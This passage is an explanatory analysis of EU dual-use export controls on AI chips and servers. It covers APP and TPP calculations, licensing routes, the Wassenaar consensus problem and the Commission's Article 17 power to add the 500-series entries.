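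Licensing and penalties differ between member states. Germany has 13 national general authorisations and France has eight, while most member states have none in use. An Italian company can send certain dual-use goods to South Korea under a national general authorisation, but a Portuguese company would have to apply for an individual or global licence unless EU002 covered the goods. The maximum prison sentence is two years in Denmark (six in aggravated cases), five in Belgium and ten in Bulgaria. German authorities can fine a company up to €40 million, whereas Bulgaria's administrative fines are capped at about €250,000.

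The 2024 figures in the European Commission's report suggest that member states refuse few licences and check a modest share of exporters. They approved dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion, or 3% of all EU goods exports, and refused 487 licences worth €0.2 billion. There was about one refusal for every 38 individual licences approved. This is a fairer measure than the Commission's, which puts refusals at 0.01% of total EU exports, because officials examine a particular buyer for each individual licence. The ratio probably still understates how strict officials are, since companies can drop doubtful sales before applying.

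The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administered the controls across the EU, an average of about 15 per member state. National authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits, although 12,093 exporters were using EU general authorisations alone. They reported 270 infringements, up from 192 in 2023, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. These totals don't show whether companies broke the rules more often or authorities became better at catching them.

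The Commission cannot give a precise breakdown by item or destination for global licences, which make up 47% of the approved value, because member states issue them in different ways. China was the largest destination for individual licences, at €9.6 billion or 36% of the total, so an EU licence requirement does not amount to a ban on trade with China. These figures predate the first AI chip entry, so they do not show how member states treat applications to export AI chips.

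The Commission has acknowledged that coordination is weak. Its White Paper of January 2024 proposed a senior political forum on export controls and a better mechanism for coordinating national lists. In June 2026 the Commission began an overall evaluation of the regulation to identify its shortcomings, with a public consultation to follow in July (European Commission, 2026).

### AI servers from Munich to Rotterdam, Osaka and Johor

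Suppose a distributor in Munich owns AI servers powerful enough to meet an Annex I entry. It trucks them to a warehouse in Rotterdam, then ships one consignment from there to a cloud company in Osaka, Japan, and another to a data centre operator in Johor, Malaysia.

The journey to Rotterdam is not an export, because the servers stay inside the customs territory. Article 11(1) requires a licence only for Annex IV items, which AI servers normally are not. The distributor notes on the delivery papers that the goods are subject to control and keeps its records. If it has already sold some of the servers to Johor when the truck leaves, those servers meet the conditions of Article 11(2), because the distributor knows they will leave the EU, no general authorisation covers AI servers for Malaysia, and the warehouse will not process them. Germany has adopted this rule, so the distributor may need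 a German licence for the truck journey. The servers for Osaka do not meet the conditions, as long as EU001 covers them. A French distributor would not need such a licence for either consignment.

The shipment to Osaka is an export of a listed item, so Article 3 requires an authorisation. EU001 provides it unless Section I excludes the server's entry. The distributor cites EU001 on the Dutch customs declaration and, if this is its first use, notifies the German licensing agency within 30 days. No official examines the Japanese buyer in advance. Once the servers are in Osaka, the EU regulation no longer governs them. If the cloud company later sells them in Malaysia, that sale falls under Japanese law and possibly US re-export rules. But if the distributor knows from the start that the servers will go on to Johor, it would be unwise to treat Japan as the destination.

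The shipment to Johor also falls under Article 3, but here the distributor needs an individual licence unless it already holds a suitable global one. Malaysia isn't an EU001 country, and EU007 includes it only for software and technology that companies transfer within their own group. The distributor is based in Germany, so it applies to the German agency and includes the buyer's end-use statement. Because the servers are in Rotterdam, the agency must consult the Netherlands under Article 14, and a Dutch objection would block the licence. The agency must also check under Article 16 whether other member states have refused essentially identical sales. It then weighs the criteria in Article 15, above all the risk that the servers will be diverted to another country. If it approves, the licence is valid throughout the EU, and the distributor presents it to Dutch customs.

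On the same route, a slightly weaker server that meets no Annex I entry needs no licence for the truck journey. It also needs none for the shipments to Osaka and Johor, unless Germany has put it on its national list or the authorities invoke one of the catch-all controls. The military clause in Article 4 would not normally apply, because neither Japan nor Malaysia is under an arms embargo. But it would apply if the distributor learned that the operator in Johor was buying for a missile factory in Russia. The distributor would then have to tell the German agency, which would decide whether to require a licence. The EU's separate sanctions on Russia would also apply.

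If the distributor only has a suspicion, for example because the operator has no website and wants delivery to a freight depot, German law under Article 4(3) does not require a licence, although a distributor in Vienna with the same suspicion would have to apply for one. Unless the German authorities have information of their own and step in, the Munich distributor can send the unlisted servers to Johor with an ordinary customs declaration.

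## How the Wassenaar list measures computing power

Until November 2025, a European exporter of AI servers mainly had to check one number, the server's Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). APP, the Wassenaar measure of a computer's speed, counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips do most of their work on shorter numbers, and some score zero. But a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips probably scores more than twice the limit.

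The participating states agreed on APP in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US law the following April. APP replaced Composite Theoretical Performance, which was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second.

### How to calculate APP

The formula is in a technical note at the end of Category 4, the computer category. Annex I reproduces it in the version that the European Commission (2025) adopted. An exporter takes each processor in the computer in turn:

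1. Count the additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that the processor can complete in one clock cycle (FPO).
2. Divide by the length of a cycle in seconds (t) to get the processor's rate, R = FPO / t.
3. Multiply the rate by a weight (W), which is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other.
4. Add up the results for all the processors: APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

A server processor with 64 cores, each completing 32 such calculations per cycle, completes 2,048 per cycle. At three billion cycles a second, its R is about 6.1 trillion calculations a second. With a weight of 0.3, the processor's APP is about 1.8 weighted teraflops (WT), or 1.8 trillion weighted calculations a second.

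Vector processors get three times the weight of other processors, which can triple the score. To count as one, a processor must have built-in instructions for calculating on whole rows of 64-bit numbers at once, at least two units to carry them out, and at least eight registers (small stores inside the processor) that each hold at least 64 numbers. The Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976, had exactly eight registers of that size. Today's server processors also work on rows of numbers, but their registers typically hold no more than eight 64-bit numbers, so they get the lower weight.

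The exporter calculates APP from the data sheet, because APP is a theoretical maximum and a lower result in a test run doesn't change it. An instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third counts as two calculations. If the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure that parts of the computer can work simultaneously, the exporter has to assume that they do. Processors that only handle disks, displays or communications don't count toward APP.

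The most important rule for AI chips is that a processor that cannot calculate on 64-bit numbers has a rate of zero, however fast it is at other calculations. Programmers can imitate 64-bit arithmetic on such a chip by combining many shorter calculations, but the note does not mention this. Even if an authority counted it, the score would be small, because each 64-bit result would take many steps.

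### The limits and how they rose

Category 4 has one APP limit for computers and a lower one for the software and know-how used to make them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) and the list of November 2025 compare as follows:

| Entry | What it covers | 2020 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A003.b | Digital computers | 29 WT | 70 WT |
| 4D001.b | Software specially designed to develop or produce computers | 15 WT | 24 WT |
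| 4E001.b | Technology to develop or produce computers | 15 WT | 24 WT |

An item needs a licence if the computer's APP exceeds the limit for that type of item, and the limit is lower for production know-how than for the computer itself. A company can therefore export a 40 WT computer without a licence under these entries, but it needs one to send a customer the know-how to produce it. The lower limit makes sense because a buyer with the know-how can build as many machines as it likes and may go on to design faster ones.

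The limit may not apply to a computer built into other equipment. For example, if a hospital scanner needs the computer to work, and the computer makes up no more than 35% of the scanner's value and so is not a "principal element" of it, the exporter only has to check whether the scanner needs a licence.

The limit for computers has risen more than ninetyfold, from 0.75 WT when APP came into use to 70 WT. The December 2009 Plenary agreed one increase, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Bureau's later rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, put another into US law. The rise to 70 WT probably dates from the 2022 Plenary, since SIPRI lists high-performance computers among the entries that changed that year. Outside the Arrangement, the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department also uses 24 WT for software, and its notes list six amendments to that line between 2009 and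 2025.

Governments raise the limit because ordinary computers get faster. If it stayed fixed, exporters would eventually need licences for machines that any office could buy, and one of Wassenaar's criteria is whether buyers can get an item elsewhere. Each increase also weakens the controls, though, and since 2020 the limit for computers has risen much faster than the limit for software and know-how. In the United States the decision is also political, because a 1998 defence law requires the President to report to Congress on changes to the limit.

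These figures are probably still current. The 2025 EU list included Wassenaar's changes up to December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Wassenaar published a newer list on 5 December 2025, as the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) reported, but the Plenary chair mentioned no change to the computer entries. AEB also mentions none in its summary of the EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026.

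### One chip with 64-bit arithmetic and one without

Nvidia designed the H100 for scientific simulation as well as AI, so it has strong 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates the fastest version at about 34 trillion 64-bit calculations a second on its general-purpose units and about 67 trillion on the units that multiply whole matrices. The chip runs at just under two billion cycles a second, so the higher figure works out to roughly 34,000 calculations per cycle. Note 3 of the technical note requires the maximum, so R is 67 trillion.

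The weight is probably 0.3, because Nvidia's chips handle threads in groups of 32 and their registers hold fewer than the 64 numbers required by the definition of a vector processor. The APP of one H100 is then 67 × 0.3, or about 20 WT. If an authority applied 0.9 instead, the result would be about 60 WT, still below the 70 WT limit.

Intel's Gaudi 3 is a newer chip built only for AI. Intel rates it at more than 1,600 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, against nearly 1,000 trillion for the H100. But it has no 64-bit arithmetic, so FPO and R are zero, and so is its APP. The 16-bit figures are peak rates from data sheets, and in practice the H100 often does better than they suggest because Nvidia's software is more mature. Even so, an APP of 20 for the H100 and zero for the Gaudi 3 does not reflect how useful the two chips are for AI.

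Customers who only train AI models don't use 64-bit circuits, so a company can make a chip with an APP of zero without trying to avoid export controls.

### When eight chips count as one computer

The way a server's chips connect to one another affects whether their scores are added together to calculate its APP. Note 6 requires the exporter to add the scores of processors that work simultaneously and share memory, if the manufacturer specially designed them to gain performance from being combined. Note 5 forbids adding the scores of processors that connect only through local networks, shared input/output connections, or links that depend on software.

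Under the technical note, memory is shared only if any processor can reach any memory location in the system, with hardware carrying the data and no software mechanism involved.

In the usual eight-chip H100 server, Nvidia's own high-speed links and switches connect the chips, and one chip can read from and write to another's memory directly. On the natural reading, Note 6 therefore applies, and the server's APP is 8 × 20.1, or about 161 WT, more than twice the 70 WT limit. Even at the lower rate of 34 trillion operations per second, the total would be about 82 WT. At the higher rate, four linked H100s would exceed the limit, but three would not.

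An exporter could dispute this by arguing that software has to set up the access before the first transfer. This objection is weak, because software sets up nearly everything in a modern computer and the hardware still makes each transfer on its own. A stronger objection is that the chips may not be able to reach every part of the host processors' memory in the same way, while the definition refers to "any memory location in the system". But accepting this objection would also exclude many of the machines that Note 6 was evidently written for.

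American practice supports the view that the old computer entries can cover AI servers. When the United States tightened its AI chip controls in 2023, it added paragraphs ending in ".z" to several existing entries for items that also meet the AI chip thresholds. A January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, named 4A003.z among the advanced computing items, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws. A law firm's note, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, reports that later US guidance on the diversion of AI chips also covers the ".z" items in Categories 3, 4 and 5. The United States would not need 4A003.z if no AI server could fall under 4A003.

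The same chips can get a different result in another server. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a card that plugs into a standard expansion slot. If the cards communicate only through the server's ordinary input/output connections, Note 5 excludes the combination and the exporter assesses each card separately. Using a weight of 0.3 throughout, the main cases come out like this:

| Configuration | APP | Above 70 WT? |
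|---|---|---|
| One H100 | About 20 WT | No |
| Eight H100s with Nvidia's direct links | About 161 WT | Yes |
| Eight H100 cards on ordinary input/output connections | 20 WT or less per card | No |
| Eight Gaudi 3 chips with two server processors | About 4 WT, all from the server processors | No |
| 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers on a local network | About 161 WT per server, no total | Yes, each server |

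Before the EU had an entry for AI chips, a distributor in Munich would therefore probably have needed a licence to send the linked H100 server to Johor, but not to send the Gaudi server. Both have needed one since November 2025, because entry 4A507 covers computers that contain the AI chips on the EU's own list.

Entry 4A003.c stops exporters from avoiding the limit by shipping a powerful computer in pieces. It covers "electronic assemblies", such as circuit boards, that a manufacturer specially designed to combine processors into a system above 70 WT, even if each board is below the limit when shipped separately. An H100 module made for the eight-chip server could fall under this entry although it scores only 20 WT. But the entry doesn't apply to boards for a product family whose largest configuration stays within the limit. An exporter could also argue that a module that works alone was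 not specially designed for combination.

### Clusters and the links between them

A cluster has no APP of its own if its servers communicate over a network. The 1,000 H100 servers in the table would total 161,000 WT, but under Note 5 the exporter cannot add them up and assesses each server separately. All of them need a licence because each one is over the limit. A thousand servers with three linked H100s each, at 60 WT per server, would need no licence under 4A003, and neither would a cluster of Gaudi servers of any size.

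This gap matters a great deal for AI because training runs lose much less speed than many older scientific programs do when spread over networked servers. Note 5 was reasonable when a network was a poor substitute for shared memory. It also meant that governments did not have to treat every building full of office computers as a supercomputer.

A separate entry, 4A003.g, covers networking equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external connections faster than two gigabytes a second per link. A 400-gigabit network port, a common size in AI clusters, carries 50 gigabytes a second. The entry excludes internal connections, passive parts such as plain cables, and "network access controllers", meaning interfaces to a shared network on which devices take turns to transmit. That definition of a network access controller fits older office networks better than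 the equipment in a modern AI data centre, but the exclusion seems intended to cover ordinary network cards.

Newer systems make it harder to tell a server from a cluster. Nvidia sells racks in which its direct links join 72 chips in 18 trays. By Nvidia's figures, a rack with its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, performs roughly 3,000 trillion 64-bit calculations a second. The rack's APP is about 900 WT if the exporter treats it as one computer with shared memory. If the exporter treats it as 18 four-chip computers, each has an APP of around 50 WT, which is below the limit. But then the switches between the trays are external connections far above two gigabytes a second, so 4A003.g could apply to them. The trays might also fall under 4A003.c.

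US exporters must still state an APP in licence applications for Category 4 computers, unless the equipment is mainly for telecommunications, according to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces. An exporter of AI servers may therefore have to calculate a figure that has little to do with how the buyer will use them.

### Neural network integrated circuits

The oldest entry that could cover AI chips is 3A001.a.9, in the electronics category. It consists of the words "neural network integrated circuits", with no definition and no threshold for speed or anything else. Neural networks are the type of program behind almost all current AI, so on a literal reading the entry covers every chip designed to run one.

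The wording of 3A001.a.9 dates from the 1990s, when neural network chips were experimental. Intel's ETANN, from 1989, had artificial neurons built into its circuits and stored the strength of each connection on the chip. Modern AI chips are mostly fast multipliers that run a neural network as one program among others. The H100 can also render graphics or simulate the weather, so it is hard to describe as a neural network circuit. Gaudi 3 and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), built for neural networks and little else, fit the wording much better. 3A001.a.9 is therefore most likely to cover the chips that score zero on APP.

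Governments have not acted as though the entry covers AI chips. American exporters generally need a licence to send 3A001 items to China, but Nvidia sold its AI chips there for years without one. If 3A001.a.9 had already applied to them, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have had much less need for new entries in October 2022. Finland has since put graphics processing units and TPUs on its national list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Article 9 of the EU regulation allows national lists only for items outside Annex I, so Finland must have thought that at least some of these chips fell outside it. Finland may also have listed them as a precaution, to avoid relying on an entry that nobody had defined.

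METI's *輸出貿易管理令の運用について* (2024), the trade ministry's notes on Japan's export control order, defines microprocessors, custom chips and many other terms in the electronics category, but not neural network circuits. It counts digital coprocessors, which take over calculations from a main processor, as microprocessors. That description fits a graphics processor quite well, but 3A001.a.3 requires a licence for microprocessors only if they are made from compound semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide, and run faster than 40 megahertz. AI chips are made from silicon, so this entry does not cover them. To control them, Japan added a new measure of computing power. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2025) defines this measure, Total Processing Performance, which takes account of the number of bits in each calculation.

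Entry 4A004 in the computer category raises a similar problem. It covers "neural computers" and "systolic array computers" and also sets no speed threshold, but it does define both terms. A neural computer must have hardware that changes the strength and number of the connections between its components in response to earlier data. An AI chip stores its weights as ordinary data in memory and its wiring stays the same, so the definition probably doesn't fit. It better describes research chips that imitate the brain.

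A systolic array is a grid of small calculating units, each of which does a small calculation and passes the result to its neighbour. Google uses such grids in its TPUs, but the entry covers only computers whose users can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates, which TPU users cannot do. However, a guide by the Japan Machinery Center, an exporters' association, illustrates this class with a "systolic neural network integrated circuit", so specialists once took the entry to include certain neural network chips. The US rule of January 2025 also named 4A004.z, so American officials evidently thought an AI item could fall under the entry.

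Another entry, 3A001.a.10, covers custom chips whose function the manufacturer does not know. It applies if the chip has more than 1,500 terminals, runs faster than three gigahertz or meets another listed criterion. Large AI chips have several thousand terminals, so an EU contract manufacturer that made one without knowing its purpose could need a licence to export it. The entry stops applying once the customer explains what the chip is for and where it will be used.

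No licensing authority appears to have published a ruling that settles the meaning of 3A001.a.9. The literal reading would require licences for cheap chips that recognise faces in doorbells or speech in toys. A note at the start of Category 3 would exempt some of them, since a chip designed for a specific function in other equipment has the same control status as that equipment, but it would not exempt a small programmable AI chip sold on its own. The narrow reading limits the entry to chips with neurons in their circuits, which would leave it almost nothing to control.

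The EU didn't resolve this when it added its own entry for AI chips in 2025. A note below 3A001.a.9 directs exporters of chips with a Total Processing Performance of 6,000 or more to the new entry, 3A501.a.16. The note suggests that the Commission expected exporters of AI chips to look at 3A001.a.9 first, but it doesn't exclude chips below that threshold from the older entry. An exporter of a chip that runs only neural networks and falls below 6,000 would be wise to ask its national authority for a written classification.

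## Why the common lists did not follow the US chip controls

The United States gave AI chips their own control list entries in October 2022. Annex I followed three years later, and the Wassenaar list still has no entry written for them. Officials and lawyers usually explain the delay like this:

1. Wassenaar can change its lists only by consensus.
2. Russia takes part, and has blocked new entries since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.
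3. Article 17 of Regulation 2021/821 lets the Commission amend Annex I only to match commitments that member states have accepted in the international export control groups.
4. The EU list therefore could not follow the American one.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule is not in dispute, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Little is publicly known about what Russia has blocked, and Article 17 of the EU regulation never bound the EU's legislators. The EU list did follow the US controls in November 2025, although Russia was still in the Arrangement and its members had agreed nothing on AI chips there.

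### What Russia is known to have blocked

The Arrangement publishes the changes its participants agree on and keeps failed proposals confidential. Outsiders therefore know about Russian objections mostly from governments that oppose Russia.

The clearest case is quantum computing, where Russia blocked US proposals for controls on certain technologies, according to Brockmann and Héau, who cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For chipmaking equipment, the only evidence is a forecast by the Dutch trade minister. When she announced national controls in March 2023, her government planned to propose them to the Wassenaar Arrangement as well, but she thought consensus unlikely and said that Russia might block them.

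In the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), which updated Annex I, the European Commission blamed "the behaviour of Russia" for the small number of changes that the export control groups made to their lists in 2024. According to *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, a client note from the law firm Akin, Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions to the Wassenaar list since 2022.

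The law firm exaggerates, because in November 2023 the participating states, including Russia, added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components and revised the controls on high-performance electronics. A year earlier they had added controls on supersonic flight technology. Russia has evidently blocked some proposals and accepted others, and the public record does not show how it decides which to block.

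None of these accounts mentions AI chips. No government appears to have said publicly that it proposed an AI chip entry in Vienna or that Russia opposed one. The University of Liège describes the items that the EU added on its own in 2025, which included AI chips, as a response to risks on which the groups could not reach unanimity. This is indirect evidence that someone may have raised AI chips in Vienna and failed to get agreement, but the description covers a whole package, from quantum computers to 3D printers, and may not hold for each item.

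The difficulty also predates the invasion. Brockmann and Héau note that by 2023 the participating states had been discussing controls on key emerging technologies for several years. They add that these technologies change so fast that a proposal can be partly out of date before the states agree on it. For AI chips, the United States had to rewrite its own thresholds after a year, even though it needed no other state's agreement.

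### What Article 17 did not prevent

Article 17(1) lets the Commission amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the export control groups or by ratifying a treaty. Until 2025, the Commission used this power to copy the groups' decisions into the annex, and lawyers thought the EU could go no further. The Finnish law firm Borenius (2024) wrote that the EU "does not have the competence" to control items outside the lists agreed in the groups.

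Article 17 of Regulation 2021/821 limits only what the Commission may do by itself. The European Parliament and the Council could have added AI chips to Annex I without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They would have used the ordinary legislative procedure, in which they decide together on a Commission proposal, as they did to adopt the regulation itself. But the regulation took nearly five years from proposal to adoption, and although an amendment for a single entry might go faster, its thresholds could still be out of date by the time it took effect.

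Governments also had a quicker route under Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821. Any member state could have put AI chips on its national list without needing approval from Russia or the EU. Several used Article 9 after 2022, but mostly for other goods.

### What the national lists covered

The EU's first compilation of national lists, in 2023, contained only a Dutch and a Spanish one, as VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) reported. Both concerned chipmaking equipment or quantum computers. Governments outside the EU were adding similar controls under their own laws. The main measures up to the end of 2024 were these:

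| State | In force | Main subject | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 2023 | Quantum computers and chipmaking equipment | No |
| Japan | July 2023 | Chipmaking equipment | Added in 2025 |
| Netherlands | September 2023 | Chipmaking equipment | No |
| France | March 2024 | Quantum computers and technology for advanced chips | No |
| United Kingdom | April 2024 | Quantum computers and technology for advanced chips | No |
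| Canada | July 2024 | Quantum computers and technology for advanced chips | No |
| Finland | September 2024 | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, 3D metal printers | Yes |

Some of these governments worked from a common text. The British *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* and Aalto University's *National control list* (2024), an unofficial English version of the Finnish list, describe the same item in the same terms. Both cover circuits that work close to absolute zero, which engineers use to run quantum computers, and both exclude the circuits that Annex I already controlled under entry 3A001.a.2. Their definitions of a chipmaker's "process design kit" also match closely. The Finnish translator may have borrowed some British wording, but the two governments were clearly controlling the same thing. Friendly states most likely agreed on the text among themselves and then enacted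 it separately.

Finland was the exception on AI chips. Its entry 3A901.c covers chips with a Total Processing Performance of 6,000 or more that can also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Entry 4A902 covers the computers that contain them.

The condition on data exchange left a gap that US officials already knew about. The first US rule, in 2022, had a similar test, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market. The United States dropped the test in October 2023. Finland adopted its version almost a year later, so a Finnish dealer could probably have exported an H800 without a licence under the Finnish entry.

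### Whether other governments wanted AI chip controls

The national lists are the best evidence for a rival explanation, that few governments wanted to control AI chips. Spain, France, Britain, Canada and Finland all controlled quantum computers on their own after the quantum proposals failed in Vienna. If Russia alone had blocked a widely supported entry for AI chips, one would expect a similar number of national entries for them. By the end of 2024, Finland was the only one of these five states that had one.

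European governments had practical reasons not to follow the US controls. Many AI chips already needed US permission to leave Europe, so a French or Spanish licence would often have been a second permission for the same shipment. It would also have given small licensing offices more work.

The US rationale was also hard to turn into a Wassenaar entry. US officials wanted to slow China down, but Wassenaar's lists don't single out any country. A government could share the US concern about Chinese military supercomputers and still doubt that a chip used mostly for commercial AI models met Wassenaar's test of military importance.

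Some participants care more about access to technology than about tighter lists. Brockmann and Héau report that Argentina, a Wassenaar participant, used its 2023 chairmanship of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stress nuclear technology's role in industrial development. Several developing countries have also joined China's complaints at the United Nations about limits on peaceful trade. A proposal on AI chips would have drawn the same complaints, and any of a dozen governments might have objected to it.

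Opinion had shifted by 2025, when all EU member states accepted an AI chip entry in May and Japan introduced controls on AI chips. Together with the United States, they account for 28 of the 42 participating states, and Norway copies the EU list. The positions of the other 13, including India, South Korea, Türkiye and Russia, are mostly not public.

The usual explanation, Russia's veto, fits recent years better than the early ones. There is little sign that many governments wanted a common entry for AI chips before about 2024, so the veto hardly mattered then. Since mid-2025 a clear majority of participating states have had or accepted such controls, and the consensus rule has become an obstacle. Russia is the most likely objector, though perhaps not the only one.

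### The White Paper of January 2024

National lists avoided the veto, but exporters in different member states then faced different rules. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls*, published on 24 January 2024, addresses this problem, with separate sections on Russia's effect on the groups and on the spread of unilateral controls.

In its *Annexes to COM(2024)25* (2024), the European Commission still called international agreement the "first best way" to build strong controls. But it proposed uniform EU controls on items that the groups would have adopted "if not for the blockage" of their decision-making, as quoted in a legal note on JD Supra. It wanted to avoid "a patchwork of national approaches", according to its announcement, which WITA reprints as *Commission Proposes New Initiatives to Strengthen Economic Security*.

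To meet the test about blockage, an item must have had enough support in Vienna to pass without the blockers. This is hard to establish because the negotiations are secret. Quantum computers probably met the test, but nobody outside the Arrangement can tell whether AI chips did. The Commission did not write this test into the regulation that eventually added them to the EU control list.

Industry broadly favoured harmonising controls. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the effort and urged the Commission and member states to coordinate more closely. A company with offices in several member states would rather check one list than several. But the idea took time to reach the list, and the next update of Annex I, published in November 2024, contained only changes that the groups themselves had agreed the year before.

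### How the new entries reached Annex I

The last three digits of an Annex I entry show where it comes from. In 3A001, the 001 marks a Wassenaar control. Numbers from 101 mark controls from the Missile Technology Control Regime, from 201 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 301 the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, and from 401 the Chemical Weapons Convention. National lists often use numbers in the 900s. The Commission used the free numbers in the 500s for items that member states had accepted without a decision by any of these bodies, including the AI chip entry, 3A501.a.16.

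The 500 series entered EU law in these steps:

1. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items.
2. On 5 June the Commission sent the documents to the Parliament and the Council, and a week later it consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which officials from the member states discuss the regulation.
3. On 8 September it adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 under Article 17(1)(a).
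4. The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and neither did.
5. The Official Journal published the regulation on 14 November, and it took effect the next day.

The legal justification depends on one sentence in recital 3 of the regulation's preamble, where the European Commission stated that the member states "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". This wording follows Article 17, which requires commitments that states have accepted as members of the groups. The recital gives the date of the notice but does not reproduce it or identify the commitments. The Commission acknowledged more directly in the explanatory memorandum that the new list included Wassenaar commitments that "have not yet been added" to the Arrangement's own list.

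Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a *Financial Times* report that this was the first time since Russia's invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

Much of the new material came from national lists. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* explains that Finnish controls on quantum technology, etching equipment, certain microscopes and 3D metal printers moved to Annex I. Finland kept its AI chip entry because the EU's differs from it. Exporters use the EU number if the EU entry applies, and the Finnish number if only the Finnish entry applies. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that the Netherlands published changes to its national rules on 24 November 2025 and backdated them to 15 November to match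 the new EU list's effective date.

The 2026 update followed a similar process. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records a Council working paper for a meeting of national experts on 27 January and a revised version dated 16 April. The member states apparently gave the Commission their second notice on 15 April. The Commission announced the result on 14 September, and Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 took effect on 20 November. It widened the range of chips covered by 3A501, according to AEB, and added more chipmaking equipment to the corresponding entry, 3B501. The revised working paper is marked "LIMITE", which restricts its circulation, so exporters could follow these negotiations little better than those in Vienna.

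The second update also came when the Commission's power to amend Annex I was coming up for renewal. The regulation granted the power for five years from 9 September 2021, and under Article 18 it renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. To help them decide, the Commission had to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the end, by 9 December 2025. It published the report on 24 July 2026, more than seven months late and after the deadline for objections. In it, the Commission argued that there was "a clear need" for the power to continue and listed its seven delegated acts so far, six of which had updated the control list.

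The late report probably doesn't affect the renewal, since the power continues unless someone objects. But the Commission announced the 2026 update five days after the original period ended, so anyone who wanted to challenge that update could cite the delay along with the arguments about Article 17 itself.

### Whether Article 17 allows this

The Commission has a good argument that it can give effect to a promise by a group of participating states to control AI chips. Article 17 refers to commitments that member states have accepted, and it doesn't say that every other participant must have accepted them too, or that the item must appear on a Wassenaar list. The Arrangement also lets its participants control more than the common lists require.

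The alternative reading would also let Russia, by refusing consensus in Vienna, stop the Commission from updating EU law on a matter on which all 27 governments agree. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this in 2021, although they may not have thought about it. They also could have stopped the Commission in 2025 but did not.

The difficulty is the phrase "as members". A participant in the Arrangement normally makes its commitments to the other participants. The notice of May 2025 was a promise among EU governments, sent to Brussels, and there is no public sign that Argentina, India or South Korea took part. If such a promise is enough, the phrase excludes almost nothing, because EU governments could describe controls on any item they agree on as a commitment they accepted as Wassenaar participants.

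The wording looks even stranger for Cyprus, which has never been a participant and so cannot accept anything as one. The word "also" in recital 3 may be there to cover it. But this objection would also count against the ordinary Wassenaar entries, which have applied in Cyprus for years through Annex I even though it never accepted them as a participant.

A further objection is that the EU treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a law for the legislators and allow the Commission to change only the rest. Deciding to control a whole class of commercial products for the first time, based on an unpublished notice, looks more like a political choice than the technical task of copying an agreed international list. The Commission would reply that the member states made the choice and that it only put their decision into legal form.

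The purpose of the controls is also debatable. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) places the White Paper within a wider programme of economic security. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, welcomed the 2025 update as "vital for the economic security of European companies". If the EU could defend an entry only on commercial grounds, the entry would be hard to present as a Wassenaar commitment, but AI chips have enough military uses to avoid this problem.

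Exporters' more practical complaint is that they cannot check whether the Commission has copied the 500 series entries faithfully, because the member states' commitments are not public. They can check an ordinary Annex I entry against the list that Wassenaar publishes. A court could order the Commission to produce the commitments, but none appears to have ruled on the question. The simplest way to bring a case would be for a company to contest a licence refusal before a national court and argue that the entry is invalid. Only the EU Court of Justice can strike down an EU regulation, so the national judge would have to refer the question of validity to it.

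The Commission's reading is probably better, since it fits the wording and all 27 governments support it, but the reference to members of the groups leaves real doubt. Legislators could remove that doubt by writing the 500 series into Article 17. The evaluation of the whole regulation would be the natural occasion. The Commission promised in the White Paper to bring that evaluation forward, but began it only in June 2026.

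The new route doesn't remove the need for consensus either. The Commission relied on all the member states having accepted the commitments, and Article 17 has no provision for a majority to bind the rest. Any of the 27 member states can probably now block a new entry, instead of any of the 42 participating states. Hungary or Malta could refuse to join the next notice, for its own reasons or as leverage in an unrelated dispute, and the governments that wanted the entry would have to go back to their national lists.

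## The EU's own entries for AI chips

The first AI chip entry that the member states agreed on, 3A501.a.16, requires a licence for any chip with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. It took effect on 15 November 2025. On 20 November 2026 the EU added data centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, provided their TPP per square millimetre is high enough. The corresponding US entry, 3A090, uses the same measures with somewhat different limits, so it covers a few well-known chips that the EU's does not.

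### How to calculate TPP

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, and it gives calculations on longer numbers more weight. The European Commission defines it in a technical note below the entry:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

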